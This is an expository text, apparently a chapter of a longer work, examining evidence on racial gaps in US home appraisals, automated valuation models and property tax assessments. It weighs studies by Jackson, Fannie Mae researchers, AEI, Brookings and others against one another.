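An American lender usually asks a licensed appraiser for an opinion of a home's value before it approves a mortgage, because it may have to sell the home if the borrower stops paying. An appraisal is a decision label, like a recruiter's verdict on an applicant, and some automated valuation models (AVMs) learn from appraisals. But researchers can check appraisals against more than they usually have in hiring: the price a buyer agreed to pay, an AVM's estimate, or a second appraiser's opinion of the same home. None of these perfectly measures the home's value, and the size of the racial gap they find depends heavily on which one they use.

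### How an appraiser reaches a value

Over 99.99 percent of the single-family appraisals that Fannie Mae received between mid-2018 and 2020 used the sales comparison approach, as Jackson found in *Mind the Appraisal Gap* (2024). (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders.) The appraiser finds at least three similar homes that sold recently, known as comparables, and adjusts each sale price for the ways in which that home differs from the one in question. Suppose the home has no garage and the appraiser picks these sales:

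| Comparable | Sale price | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same street, sold last month, has a garage | $315,000 | −$15,000 for the garage | $300,000 |
| Same area, sold eight months ago | $286,000 | +$8,000 for the rise in prices since | $294,000 |
| A mile away in a cheaper area | $262,000 | +$20,000 for the location | $282,000 |

The average of the adjusted prices is $292,000. An appraiser who trusted the first sale most might settle on $298,000. One who saw no difference between the two areas would leave out the location adjustment and get an average of about $285,000. Another might replace the third sale with one from a more expensive area and get a value above $300,000. An appraiser could defend any of these values, so bias, conscious or not, can easily affect which one they choose.

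Appraisers once took race into account openly. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made that illegal, but an appraiser may still compare a Black owner's home with cheaper homes elsewhere. Jackson, who works at a US bank regulator, found some evidence that appraisers in majority-minority neighbourhoods used comparable sales that were farther away and less recent when the buyer was Black or Asian than when the buyer was white. However, poor choices of comparables are common in general. *Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) describes a review of over 2,000 appraisals by Fannie Mae's appraisers. They found comparables that were too distant or too dissimilar both in appraisals that looked too high and in those that looked too low.

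### Appraisals and contract prices

When someone buys a home, the appraisal can be compared with the price in the sales contract, which is good evidence of the home's value if the buyer and seller are strangers bargaining in an open market. Jackson used data on over 10 million purchase appraisals from mid-2018 to the end of 2020. He reduced each contract price by any money the seller promised to give back to the buyer, and called an appraisal low if it fell below the reduced price.

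About 9 percent of appraisals were low. The rate was 8.4 percent for white buyers and about 12 to 13 percent for Black and Hispanic buyers. It was over five percentage points higher in mostly minority neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. When Jackson controlled for 61 features of the home, the date, the metropolitan area and neighbourhood facts such as income, this difference fell to 1.7 points. The difference was 4.3 points between neighbourhoods with at least 80 percent minority residents and those with at most 20 percent.

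Jackson found that Black, Hispanic and Asian buyers were more likely to get a low appraisal than white buyers of similar homes in the same metropolitan area or county, but less likely to get one when the comparison was limited to a single census tract, which is roughly a neighbourhood.

An invented example shows how Black buyers can get low appraisals less often than white buyers in each tract but more often overall. In one tract, 8 percent of 900 white buyers and 7 percent of 100 Black buyers get low appraisals. In another, 14 percent of 200 white buyers and 13 percent of 800 Black buyers do. The overall rate is 12.3 percent for Black buyers and 9.1 percent for white buyers, because most of the Black buyers buy where low appraisals are common.

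The gap in purchases seems to lie mainly between neighbourhoods. That makes sense because an appraiser usually meets the seller or an agent and may know only the buyer's name from the contract.

Jackson's estimates don't support his statement that minority buyers in minority neighbourhoods are nearly twice as likely as white buyers there to get a low appraisal. Compared with buying in a mostly white neighbourhood, buying in a minority one raised the chance of a low appraisal by 1.3 percentage points for white buyers and by about one point more for Black and Hispanic buyers. The increase is nearly twice as large for Black and Hispanic buyers, but because it adds to a rate of around 10 percent, their chance of a low appraisal is at most about a tenth higher than that of white buyers in the same neighbourhoods.

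Contract prices are a seriously flawed yardstick for appraisals because appraisers usually know them. In Jackson's data, 99.9 percent of appraisers reported reviewing the contract. In *Have Property Valuation Inequalities Diminished in Black and Hispanic/Latino Neighborhoods?*, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, reports on 27.7 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 26 percent equalled the contract price exactly, 65 percent were above it and only 9 percent were below it.

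An appraiser has a sensible reason to stay close to the contract price, since it may be the best single piece of evidence about what the home would sell for. A less respectable reason is probably to avoid disrupting the sale. Lenders generally base the loan on the price or the appraisal, whichever is lower, so a value at or just above the price lets the sale go ahead, while a lower one can delay it and annoy the people who expect to earn fees from it.

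Appraisers' habit of matching the contract price may hide some bias. Suppose an appraiser would have valued a $300,000 home at $290,000 because of who lives nearby, but sees the contract and writes $300,000. The data then contain no trace of the appraiser's prejudice. Comparing appraisals with contract prices also misses prejudice among buyers. If buyers avoid Black neighbourhoods, homes there sell for less, and an appraisal that matches the lower price will look accurate.

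### When a low appraisal helps the buyer

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 with a 3 percent down payment, and the appraisal comes in at $290,000. The lender will lend 97 percent of $290,000, or $281,300, so the buyer must find $18,700 instead of $9,000. But if the seller cuts the price to $290,000, the buyer saves $10,000. Williamson and Palim cite research in which more than half of contracts with even slightly low appraisals led to a renegotiation, and 80 percent did when the shortfall was larger.

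A low appraisal protects a buyer who has offered too much. But if the appraiser undervalued the home, the buyer gets a bargain at the seller's expense, and in a Black neighbourhood the seller is often Black.

Some buyers also lose the loan. In Jackson's data, lenders turned down about 4 percent of applications. A low appraisal raised the chance of denial by 3.9 percentage points for white applicants, 4.7 for Hispanic applicants and 5.6 for Black applicants, after he adjusted for credit scores, debts and similar factors. Black and Hispanic buyers may find it harder to come up with the extra cash or get the seller to lower the price.

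### The dispute over socioeconomic status

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that much of this research mistakes the effects of socioeconomic status for those of race. Peter (2022) made this argument to a congressional committee in *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*.

One study he criticized was a well-known 2018 paper from the Brookings Institution, another think tank. Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger had found that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were worth 23 percent less than similar homes in neighbourhoods with few or no Black residents. AEI reproduced the study and got a discount of about 22 percent. The discount disappeared when AEI also controlled for only one more variable, the neighbourhood's average credit score.

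Perry and Rothwell disputed the use of credit scores as a control. Peter replied that the scores are race-neutral and predict home values very well. But a control that predicts values well can still be the wrong one for this purpose. If past discrimination lowered both the credit scores of Black families and the value of homes in their neighbourhoods, controlling for credit scores removes some of that discrimination's effect from the estimate. Peter himself writes that low socioeconomic status partly reflects past racism and lingering bias.

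The Brookings figure is weak evidence about appraisers. It is based on owners' estimates of their homes' value, so the discount could reflect what buyers are willing to pay.

AEI's other argument, which is more relevant to appraisals, is that low appraisals are common in minority neighbourhoods because many buyers there are inexperienced and offer too much. AEI gauges inexperience by the share of buyers with loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which are popular with first-time buyers. When AEI applied its full set of controls, the gap in low appraisals disappeared for Black neighbourhoods and fell by half for Hispanic ones.

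Jackson's study partly addresses this. When he controlled for the share of FHA loans, income, age and the proportion of households with children, the gap fell from over five points to 1.7. AEI therefore seems right that much of the gap is associated with differences other than race, but probably wrong that all of it is. Jackson didn't control for neighbourhood credit scores in that comparison, so AEI could still argue that they explain the rest.

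Jackson also does not call the remaining gap discrimination. Appraisers' offices are mostly in white areas, and some appraisers may know minority neighbourhoods less well. He found that low appraisals were more common when the racial make-up of the appraiser's neighbourhood differed more from that of the property's, but the effect was tiny. A 10-percentage-point difference in the minority share went with a 0.07-point increase in the rate of low appraisals.

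### Appraisals and automated valuations

When a homeowner refinances a mortgage, the appraiser has no contract price to match and usually meets the owner. Bias against individual owners should therefore be easier to find in refinancing than in purchases, but researchers need another estimate of the home's value, usually from an automated valuation model (AVM).

Williamson and Palim compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of Fannie Mae's AVMs. These were the median differences:

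| Owner and neighbourhood | Appraisal compared with first AVM | Appraisal compared with second AVM |
|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25 percent | −0.63 percent |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84 percent | +0.63 percent |
| Black owner, majority-white | −0.58 percent | −0.39 percent |
| White owner, majority-white | +0.42 percent | +0.65 percent |

All the medians are under 2 percent. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, white owners did 2.1 points better than Black owners by the first model and 1.3 points better by the second. In majority-white neighbourhoods, the difference was about one point by either model.

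Large differences had a clearer pattern. Williamson and Palim called a home overvalued if the appraisal was at least 10 percent above the AVM's estimate. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, 23 percent of white-owned homes and 13 percent of Black-owned homes were overvalued. Between 12 and 14 percent of homes in every group were undervalued by the same margin. Since an overvalued home lets its owner borrow more, Black owners could be at a disadvantage even if appraisers rarely undervalued their homes.

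The cause might be gentrification rather than the owner's race, a possibility Williamson and Palim mention. White owners may live in the parts of Black neighbourhoods where prices are rising fastest, and an AVM's estimates may lag behind. Williamson and Palim also looked at why Fannie Mae's software had flagged some appraisals in majority-Black neighbourhoods as too high. For white-owned homes, the most common specific reason was that the appraiser had used comparables from outside the immediate area when there were suitable ones nearby. This accounted for 16.5 percent of the flagged appraisals of white-owned homes, compared with 8.6 percent for Black-owned homes. An appraiser could make this mistake by assuming that a white owner's home belonged with those in a more expensive area next door, or by thinking that the neighbourhood was changing.

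In *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022) studied over 220,000 refinances from 2000 to 2007 by New Century, a large subprime lender. They knew the appraisers' names, so they could compare different valuations by the same appraiser and infer each appraiser's probable race. Relative to an outside company's AVM estimates, appraisers valued Black-owned homes 0.9 percentage points lower than comparable white-owned homes, and Hispanic-owned homes 0.7 points lower. For a home with the average appraisal of $278,000, the Black–white gap is about $2,300. Press reports had described discounts of around 25 percent.

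In purchase applications, the same researchers found that only 2 to 3 percent of appraisals were below the contract price, and they found no systematic bias against minority buyers. This fits the idea that appraisers have little room for bias when they know the price.

Ambrose and colleagues also tested 7,922 appraisers individually. Only 1.8 percent valued minority-owned homes significantly lower, fewer than the 2.5 percent expected by chance. But this test was far too weak to detect a small bias. Appraisals relative to the AVM had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, so a single appraiser would have to value roughly 16,000 homes in each group before the test could reliably detect a gap of 0.9 points. When they added controls and estimated a gap for each appraiser, the results pointed to small gaps for many appraisers rather than huge ones for a few.

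AEI's study of over 240,000 loans had concluded that racial bias in refinance appraisals was uncommon and not systemic. Peter told Congress that an early version of the paper by Ambrose and colleagues confirmed this. The later version, which covers more groups and classifies appraisers' race differently, reports systematically lower appraisals for minority owners.

### The appraiser's race

Black owners got similarly low valuations from Black and white appraisers. Compared with white owners who had white appraisers, they got valuations 0.8 points lower from white appraisers and 0.6 points lower from Black appraisers, and the difference between these two figures could easily be chance. The results were similar for Hispanic owners. Ambrose and colleagues suggest that appraisers of every race share an implicit bias against minority owners.

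Their figures also imply a larger gap between white and Black owners with Black appraisers (2.3 points) than with white ones (0.8 points), which they don't discuss. The gap was larger because Black appraisers valued white-owned homes 1.7 points higher than white appraisers did. Black appraisers may have worked in different markets, so this doesn't necessarily mean they were more biased. Jackson similarly found that, in purchases, minority appraisers were more likely to give low appraisals, especially to Black and Hispanic buyers. On this evidence, recruiting more minority appraisers, which reformers often propose, would not close the gap by itself.

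### A yardstick that may share the bias

Fannie Mae built its AVMs using a database of more than 54 million appraisals. Williamson and Palim call these models neutral benchmarks, but if the models were trained on appraised values, they could have learned the appraisers' bias too.

Suppose appraisers undervalue every home in a Black neighbourhood by 5 percent. An AVM that uses location as an input learns to do the same, so comparing its estimates with the appraisals shows no gap.

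Suppose instead that appraisers undervalue only the Black-owned homes, by 5 percent, and that Black families own 80 percent of the homes in the neighbourhood. The AVM has no data on who owns which home, so it values all of them 4 percent too low. Appraisals are then about 1 percent below the AVM's estimates for Black-owned homes and about 4 percent above them for white-owned homes. The 5-point gap remains, but it looks as if appraisers mostly overvalue white-owned homes.

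The results from majority-Black neighbourhoods look rather like this second case. But by the same reasoning, most of the gap in majority-white neighbourhoods should appear as undervaluation of Black-owned homes. Williamson and Palim didn't find that, so shared bias is at best part of the explanation.

It also matters which data from the database the AVMs used. Appraisal records contain both the sale prices of the comparables and the appraiser's opinion of value. A model trained only on sale prices wouldn't copy that opinion directly, but it could still pick up an appraiser's harsh judgment of a home's condition.

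An AVM can have biases of its own without learning from appraisals, and some research finds that AVMs make larger errors in minority neighbourhoods. Ambrose and colleagues tried to correct for this. They took a sample of purchases for which they had both the AVM's estimate and the price, and fitted a formula of this kind:

ln(price) = ρ × ln(AVM estimate) + an amount for the buyer's race + other controls,

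where ρ describes how the price changes with the AVM's estimate. For Black and Asian buyers, the estimates were about 2 percent below the price. The researchers used the formula to predict a price for each refinanced home, then compared the appraisals with these predictions. The gap rose from 0.9 to 3.6 points for Black owners and from 0.7 to 2 points for Hispanic owners. It still didn't depend noticeably on the appraiser's race.

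The correction assumes that buyers of every race paid what their homes were worth. If Black buyers paid 2 percent too much, the AVM was right and the correction introduced an error.

The AVM's estimates were slightly above the prices that Hispanic buyers paid, so correcting for this should have narrowed the Hispanic gap, but the gap nearly tripled. Some other part of the formula must have widened it, perhaps the way it rescales cheap and expensive homes. That part may also account for some of the increase for Black owners, so the 3.6-point figure is much less certain than the 0.9-point one.

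### Paired visits

A paired visit is a paired test in which two appraisers value the same home and only the apparent owner changes. Homeowners came up with the idea. A Black couple in Marin City, California, got an appraisal of $995,000. They then asked a white friend to pose as the owner, and a different appraiser valued the home at $1.48 million. News reports of such cases can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out owners who get the same figure twice.

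The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an American group that campaigns for fair lending, ran a more systematic version. *Faulty Foundations* (Lilien, 2022) describes seven tests with four interracial couples in the Baltimore area. For each test, the coalition hired two appraisers from randomly chosen companies. One met only the Black partner and the other only the white partner. Before each visit, the couple removed family photographs and anything else that might reveal the absent partner's race.

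One appraiser never delivered a report to the Black partner, which left six pairs. The valuations averaged $6,833, or about 1.7 percent, higher for the white partners.

This average comes from very mixed results. In two tests, the white partner's valuation was higher by $40,000 and $46,000. All six differences add up to only $41,000, so across the other four tests, the Black partners' valuations must have been higher by a net $45,000. The average therefore has a standard error of at least $11,000, and six pairs are too few to establish that appraisers value homes lower when they meet a Black owner. If further tests varied as much, reliably detecting an average difference of $6,833 would take about 130 pairs.

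Each test used two different appraisers, so part of the scatter is ordinary disagreement. One appraiser who took part twice provides slightly better evidence. They gave the lower of the two valuations after meeting a Black owner in the first test, and the higher one after meeting a white owner in the last. A habit of valuing homes low can't explain the lower valuation, though chance still could.

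The differences in service are more striking. Apart from the missing report, one appraiser took nearly 11 weeks to send a report to a Black owner but 17 days to send one to a white owner. No white owner waited more than 22 days. Appraisers who met Black owners also chose comparables that were, on average, 39 percent farther away.

Lilien acknowledges several limits. All the tests took place around one city, and most of the homes were in areas where at least 75 percent of residents were Black. In six of the seven tests, the Black partner was a woman and the white partner was a man, so an appraiser might have reacted to the owner's sex rather than race. A larger study could fix these problems, but a paired test of any size could not detect bias against the neighbourhood, because both appraisers visit the same address.

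### Newer research and public appraisal data

Sex may independently affect appraisals. Bosshardt, Kedia and Zhang (2025) found in *The Male and Female Gap in Home Appraisals* that women received appraisals 2.5 percent lower than men did for comparable homes, and that the gap was barely smaller when the appraiser was a woman.

Reinvestment Fund (2025) reported that lenders in Philadelphia were more likely to refuse to refinance a mortgage because of the collateral (the home itself) if the owner was Black or lived in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Such refusals are only a rough guide to appraisal bias, because in Jackson's data on purchases, just over 40 percent of the applications that lenders refused on those grounds had a low appraisal.

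FHFA began publishing statistics on low appraisals by neighbourhood in 2022. From 2013 to 2023, 8.1 percent of appraisals were low in majority-white neighbourhoods, 13.9 percent in majority-Black ones and 16.1 percent in majority-Hispanic ones. In March 2022 a federal task force published a plan to reduce appraisal bias. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods was 6.0 percentage points before the task force began work and 3.8 points after it published the plan. The gap between Hispanic and white neighbourhoods fell from 8.3 to 5.1 points.

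FHFA doesn't claim that the plan caused the change. The gaps narrowed partly because low appraisals became more common in white neighbourhoods. That might reflect a change in the housing market, since a campaign against undervaluing minority homes wouldn't obviously have that effect.

Goldstein and Squires (2026) note in *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever* that the government disbanded the task force in 2025 and that FHFA has released no annual figures for years after 2023.

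A law that took effect on July 11, 2026 could eventually lead to better data. Section 704 of the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* requires the Government Accountability Office, which does research for the U.S. Congress, to report within 240 days, by early March 2027, on whether a public database of appraisals is feasible. The section also requires lenders that make federally backed mortgages to have a procedure for borrowers who want an appraiser to reconsider a valuation, or who want another appraisal.

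The database would contain individual appraisals held by federal housing agencies or by FHFA on behalf of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The office must consider whether the database could include records back to 2017. Older records may be hard to combine with new ones, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced a new appraisal reporting standard on November 2, according to NAHB (2026), the home builders' trade association.

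The office must also consider whether the database could include AVM estimates and whether the government could match the appraisals with public mortgage records, which include the borrower's race. If both happen, outside researchers could repeat Fannie Mae's comparison and see whether the gap changes with an AVM that wasn't trained on appraisals.

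## Automated valuations compared with sale prices and human experts

An automated valuation model can copy appraisers' bias if its developers train it on appraisals, but most of these models learn mainly from past sale prices. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) describes these prices as the most important input. A model trained on these outcomes can still serve some neighbourhoods worse than others.

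### How developers train an AVM

The traditional method is a hedonic model, which adds up the value of a home's features. The developer collects recent sales and fits a formula such as

ln(price) = a + b₁ × ln(floor area) + b₂ × bathrooms + an amount for the neighbourhood + an amount for the date.

The developer fits the formula by choosing the numbers that bring its estimates closest to the recorded prices, then uses it to value homes that haven't sold. Many newer AVMs use decision trees or neural networks, which can learn, for example, that a third bathroom adds more to the price of a large house than a small one. Some also estimate a home's condition from photographs.

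Another method starts from the home's own last sale. A sample report in Freddie Mac's *Home Value Explorer* (2022) covers a house in Durham, North Carolina, that sold for $177,000 in 2011. If local prices had since risen to 2.2 times their 2011 level, this method would value the house at about $389,000. Freddie Mac's AVM, which blends the two methods, valued it at $389,041, with a range from $339,232 to $446,143. That range extends about one standard deviation of the model's expected error in each direction, so roughly a third of such houses would sell outside it.

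The two methods pass on past discrimination differently. Suppose the seller in 2011 got 5 percent too little because buyers knew the family was Black. An estimate based on that sale will still be 5 percent too low today, whoever owns the house. A hedonic model averages over many sales, so one unfair price has little effect on it, but it learns any discount that applies to the whole neighbourhood.

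### Sale prices, appraisals or both

Suppose similar homes in a Black neighbourhood sell for $200,000 on average, and appraisers undervalue them by 5 percent when the owners refinance. An AVM trained on the sales will estimate $200,000, and one trained on the refinance appraisals will estimate $190,000. If the developer mixes equal numbers of both without marking which is which, the estimate will be $195,000.

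A developer can avoid this by marking which labels are appraisals and fitting a difference between appraisals and prices that can vary by neighbourhood. The model can then learn what a garage is worth from both kinds of label, and the developer can use it to predict sale prices. Mixed data are common enough for this to matter. Freddie Mac, for example, has used both sales records and past appraisals for its automated valuations, according to the trade publication Appraisal Buzz.

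Appraisers can also influence sale prices, because a low appraisal often leads the buyer and seller to renegotiate. This effect is probably small. Suppose 14 percent of purchases in Black neighbourhoods and 8 percent in white ones get a low appraisal, and the seller cuts the price by 5 percent in half of those cases. Average prices would then fall by 0.35 percent in Black neighbourhoods and 0.2 percent in white ones.

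Sale price data also has gaps. A home that hasn't sold for decades has no recent sale price, and some states don't make prices public. Freddie Mac uses data from its own loans in those states, which would leave out homes that people bought with cash.

### Three faults

An AVM can value a neighbourhood's homes too low on average. It can make larger errors there than elsewhere, some too high and some too low. Or it can predict prices correctly where discrimination has lowered the prices. Take two homes that each sold for $200,000 but would have fetched $230,000 in a market without discrimination:

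| Fault | Estimates for the two homes | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low on average | $190,000 and $190,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Large errors in both directions | $170,000 and $230,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Faithful prediction of lowered prices | $200,000 and $200,000 | $0 | $0 |

A model that exactly predicts lowered prices gets a perfect score when its developer checks it against sale prices. Brown and Engler consider this fault inherent in the design of current AVMs because these models learn from past prices and use location as an input.

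Researchers disagree about how much discrimination lowers prices. Perry, Rothwell and Harshbarger found a 23 percent discount for majority-Black neighbourhoods, which fell to 16 or 9 percent when critics left out the poorest and richest neighbourhoods. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* objects that this removes poor Black neighbourhoods and rich white ones, which are part of the market. Even after such controls, the discount may reflect other differences between neighbourhoods, so it isn't a direct measure of discrimination.

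### Errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods

Most research on AVMs and race has measured the size of errors as a percentage of the sale price, which makes the same dollar error look larger for a cheaper home. A $20,000 error is 20 percent of the price of a $100,000 home but 5 percent of the price of a $400,000 home. Neal, Zhu and Young (2021), in *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, attribute the larger errors in those neighbourhoods to consistently lower sale prices.

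The percentage still matters to borrowers. Suppose both owners want to borrow 80 percent of their homes' value, and each of the AVM's estimates is $20,000 too low. The $80,000 loan on the cheaper home looks like 100 percent of its value, and a lender may refuse it. The $320,000 loan on the other home looks like 84 percent.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, studied Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, D.C. According to Brown and Engler's summary, percentage errors were about twice as large in majority-Black neighbourhoods as in majority-white ones, and fluctuated more over time.

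In *To Err Is Automated*, Neal, Perry and Zhu looked more closely at Atlanta by combining home sales from 2018 with maps from the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that graded neighbourhoods for lending risk in the 1930s. The term "redlining" comes from the agency's low grades for many Black areas.

| Neighbourhoods in Atlanta | Size of AVM error as a share of price |
|---|---|
| Majority-white | 12.5 percent |
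| Majority-Black | 31.1 percent |
| Majority-Black and historically redlined | 43.1 percent |

Low prices might account for much of this gap. The researchers estimate that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sold for 64.2 percent less than homes in majority-white ones, other things equal. If a home in a majority-white neighbourhood sold for $300,000, a comparable home in a majority-Black one would sell for about $107,000, and the errors would be about $37,500 and $33,400 respectively. This calculation is rough because it combines average errors with an adjusted price difference, but it suggests that the AVM was about as accurate in dollars in both places.

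Even among homes with the same sale price, Neal and colleagues found that the error was 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas. That amounts to $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296.

These figures measure only the size of errors, so an AVM that overvalued every home by 31 percent would get the same result as one that undervalued every home by that much. There is less evidence on the direction of the errors. Brown and Engler report that AVM errors in Black neighbourhoods are split fairly evenly between overvaluation and undervaluation, whereas Ambrose and colleagues found estimates about 2 percent below the prices that Black buyers paid.

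Veros, which sells AVMs, found no racial difference in the size of its errors. According to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*, the company compared its estimates with purchase prices and found that the differences for mostly Black, Hispanic and Asian areas were at most one basis point (0.01 percentage points). It also considered the age and size of the homes and the share that had sold. If homes in Black neighbourhoods sell less often and Veros adjusted for that, the adjustment would remove part of a gap that homeowners there experience. Veros also has a commercial interest in the result, but its AVM may be better than the one the Urban Institute studied.

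An AVM can also look accurate because it doesn't value difficult homes. Lenders' AVMs often return no estimate when the data are poor, and Freddie Mac's AVM returns one for about 85 percent of the properties that users submit. If the missing homes are mostly in Black neighbourhoods, a comparison of errors will understate the problem. A full audit would therefore compare both how often the AVM returns an estimate and how accurate its estimates are.

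### Noise and bias in refinancing

An AVM can be as useful to a lender as a biased appraiser even if its random errors are larger. Suppose an appraiser's values are 3 percent too high on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The mean squared error is 9 + 36 = 45. An AVM with no average error and a standard deviation of 6.7 points has about the same mean squared error. Over thousands of loans, the AVM's errors mostly cancel out, but the appraiser's values are still about 3 percent too high on average.

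*AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) studied this trade-off between noise and bias. The bias was a tendency to confirm the value that the borrower or loan officer had put on the application, not a racial bias. Appraisers are supposed to ignore that figure, yet 7.5 percent of the appraisals in 2 million refinance files from 2013 to 2017 matched it. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little concluded that rounding and coincidence couldn't explain this. Matches were more common when the loan was large relative to the home's value and when the initial figure was high compared with an AVM's estimate. About 40 percent of appraisers never produced a match, so the habit was much more common among some appraisers than others.

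The researchers then tested which valuation better predicted whether a borrower would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. They fitted one model using the loan as a share of the appraisal and another using it as a share of the AVM's estimate. Converted to the AUC scale used earlier, the appraisal model scored 84.1 percent and the AVM model scored 83.8 percent. Replacing appraisals with AVM estimates only for the appraisers who tended to match the initial figure improved the first model by less than 0.1 points.

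The two kinds of valuation were therefore about equally useful for ranking borrowers by risk. But valuation errors don't always change the ranking. If appraisers added 5 percent to every home's value, the order of the borrowers would hardly change, although every loan would be riskier than it looked. Credit scores and other facts about the borrower also help the model, which makes a difference between the valuations harder to detect. Because the researchers didn't compare racial groups, a lender can't tell from this study whether switching to an AVM would help minority borrowers.

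### Auction houses and paintings

The art market offers a more direct comparison, because auction houses publish experts' estimates before each sale. Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues (2023), in *Biased Auctioneers*, trained a neural network on nearly a million paintings that auction houses had offered between 2008 and 2014. The inputs included the artist, size, materials, auction house and an image of the painting. They then tested it on more than 57,000 paintings from 2015:

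| Valuation | Share of the variation in (log) prices explained |
|---|---|
| Linear hedonic model | 67.7 percent |
| Neural network | 74.2 percent |
| Auction houses' experts | Over 90 percent |

The experts did best, but Aubry and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest. Experts know about a painting's condition and past owners, and their published estimates may influence bidders.

The labels also bias the comparison in the experts' favour. About a third of the paintings in the full data set failed to sell because no bid reached the seller's minimum, and the researchers gave each of these a price equal to 75 percent of the auction house's low estimate. The experts' estimates therefore predict the prices of unsold paintings well by construction. Because these prices come from expert estimates rather than sales, the network also learned partly from decision labels.

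The network was still useful for finding the experts' mistakes. Paintings it valued highly relative to the expert's estimate went unsold about 25 percent of the time, compared with more than 45 percent for those it valued relatively low.

Experts also repeated their errors. The researchers grouped paintings by how the artist's prices had compared with estimates in earlier years. In 2015, prices in the lowest quarter still averaged about 21 percent below the estimates, counting the figures assigned to unsold works, while prices in the highest quarter were about equal to the estimates. A second network, trained to predict the experts' errors directly, explained 6.7 percent of the variation in those errors. This share is modest, but the errors would have been unpredictable if the experts had used all the available information.

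Some of these errors may be deliberate, since a high estimate can attract sellers and a low one can attract bidders, but the method would work either way. A lender with both appraisals and later sale prices could similarly train a model to predict its appraisers' errors. A model trained only to imitate the appraisers couldn't do this, because its training data would not include the sale prices needed to identify those errors.

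### Property tax assessments

The main worry about appraisals is that they value minority owners' homes too low, whereas in property taxation owners are harmed when the value is too high. American local governments tax homes in proportion to their officially assessed value, which larger jurisdictions usually estimate with AVMs. If a home's assessment is too high relative to its market price, its owner pays more than a fair share.

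Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, examined 6.9 million homes outside California. They compared each home's assessment with its sale price in the same year, using

ln(assessment) − ln(sale price) = an amount for the tax jurisdiction and year + an amount for the owner's race + error.

The comparison is between owners who face the same tax rates and receive the same public services. Relative to sale price, assessments were 12.7 percent higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8 percent higher for Black and Hispanic owners together. A typical minority owner paid an extra $300 to $390 in tax a year as a result.

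Differences between neighbourhoods accounted for just over half of the gap, and the main reason seems to be that assessments respond too little to location. If identical houses sell for $300,000 in one neighbourhood and $150,000 in another, an assessor whose model treats the two areas as too similar might value them at $280,000 and $170,000. The assessments are 93 percent and 113 percent of the sale prices, so the owner of the cheaper house pays about 21 percent more tax for each dollar of sale price. Because of residential segregation, minority owners more often live in the overassessed areas.

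This can happen even if the assessor trains the model on accurate sale prices and has no information about race. It is another example of bias from missing inputs. Removing location from the model to make it fairer would widen the gap. In a trial calculation, Avenancio-León and Howard found that using public price indexes for each postal area could reduce the inequality by up to 70 percent.

The rest of the gap was within small areas of about 1,200 people, where assessments were 5.9 percent higher for Black owners. Appeals may explain part of this. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, Black owners were slightly less likely to appeal than white owners nearby. When they did appeal, they were 2.2 percentage points less likely to win, and successful appeals brought them smaller reductions. Each annual round of appeals widened the gap by about 0.2 percent. Over 14 years, the typical length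 of ownership there, this would add up to 2.8 percent, roughly half of the 5.9 percent gap.

The researchers also checked whether minority owners sold their homes for too little, which would make their assessments look high. They found that Black and Hispanic sellers received 2 to 3 percent more than white sellers in the same small area, relative to what earlier prices and local price growth predicted. So the true gap in assessments is, if anything, slightly larger than the measured one.

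Whether a model is at fault for accurately predicting prices that discrimination has lowered depends on what the valuation is for. If discrimination has reduced a home's price by $30,000, a valuation that includes the reduction limits how much the owner can borrow. For tax purposes the same valuation is correct, because ignoring the reduction would mean taxing the owner on wealth they don't have.

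### When estimates move prices

Sale prices are less independent as labels if buyers and sellers look at an AVM's estimates first. Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates called Zestimates for about 104 million homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) measured their effect on sale prices in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. It used three updates to Zillow's algorithm in 2019, which suddenly changed the estimates for reasons unrelated to changes in the homes. This helps separate their effect from that of, say, a good kitchen, which can raise both the estimate and the price.

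When Zillow's estimate rose by 1 percent before a home went on the market, the seller's asking price rose by 0.733 percent. After listing, a 1 percent higher estimate raised the final price by 0.081 percent among homes with the same asking price. Zillow's algorithm uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones, so an error in an estimate can affect the prices later used as labels.

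In simulations, Fu and colleagues found that such errors soon faded, because each effect was smaller than the one before it and errors for different homes partly cancelled out. Data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic supported this. Prices in some postal areas jumped above or fell below the general trend in March 2020, but these differences disappeared within a few months.

If estimates affect sale prices only weakly, one-off errors fade, but a bias that the algorithm recreates in each round persists. Suppose a 1 percent change in the estimate moves sale prices by 0.15 percent, a figure from an unpublished study that Brown and Engler cite, and that the next model learns from those prices. If the model undervalues a neighbourhood by 10 percent once, its next estimates will be 1.5 percent too low and the ones after that about 0.2 percent too low. If a lasting defect takes off 10 percent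 in every round, the total undervaluation will settle at about 11.8 percent, of which feedback accounts for only 1.8 percentage points.

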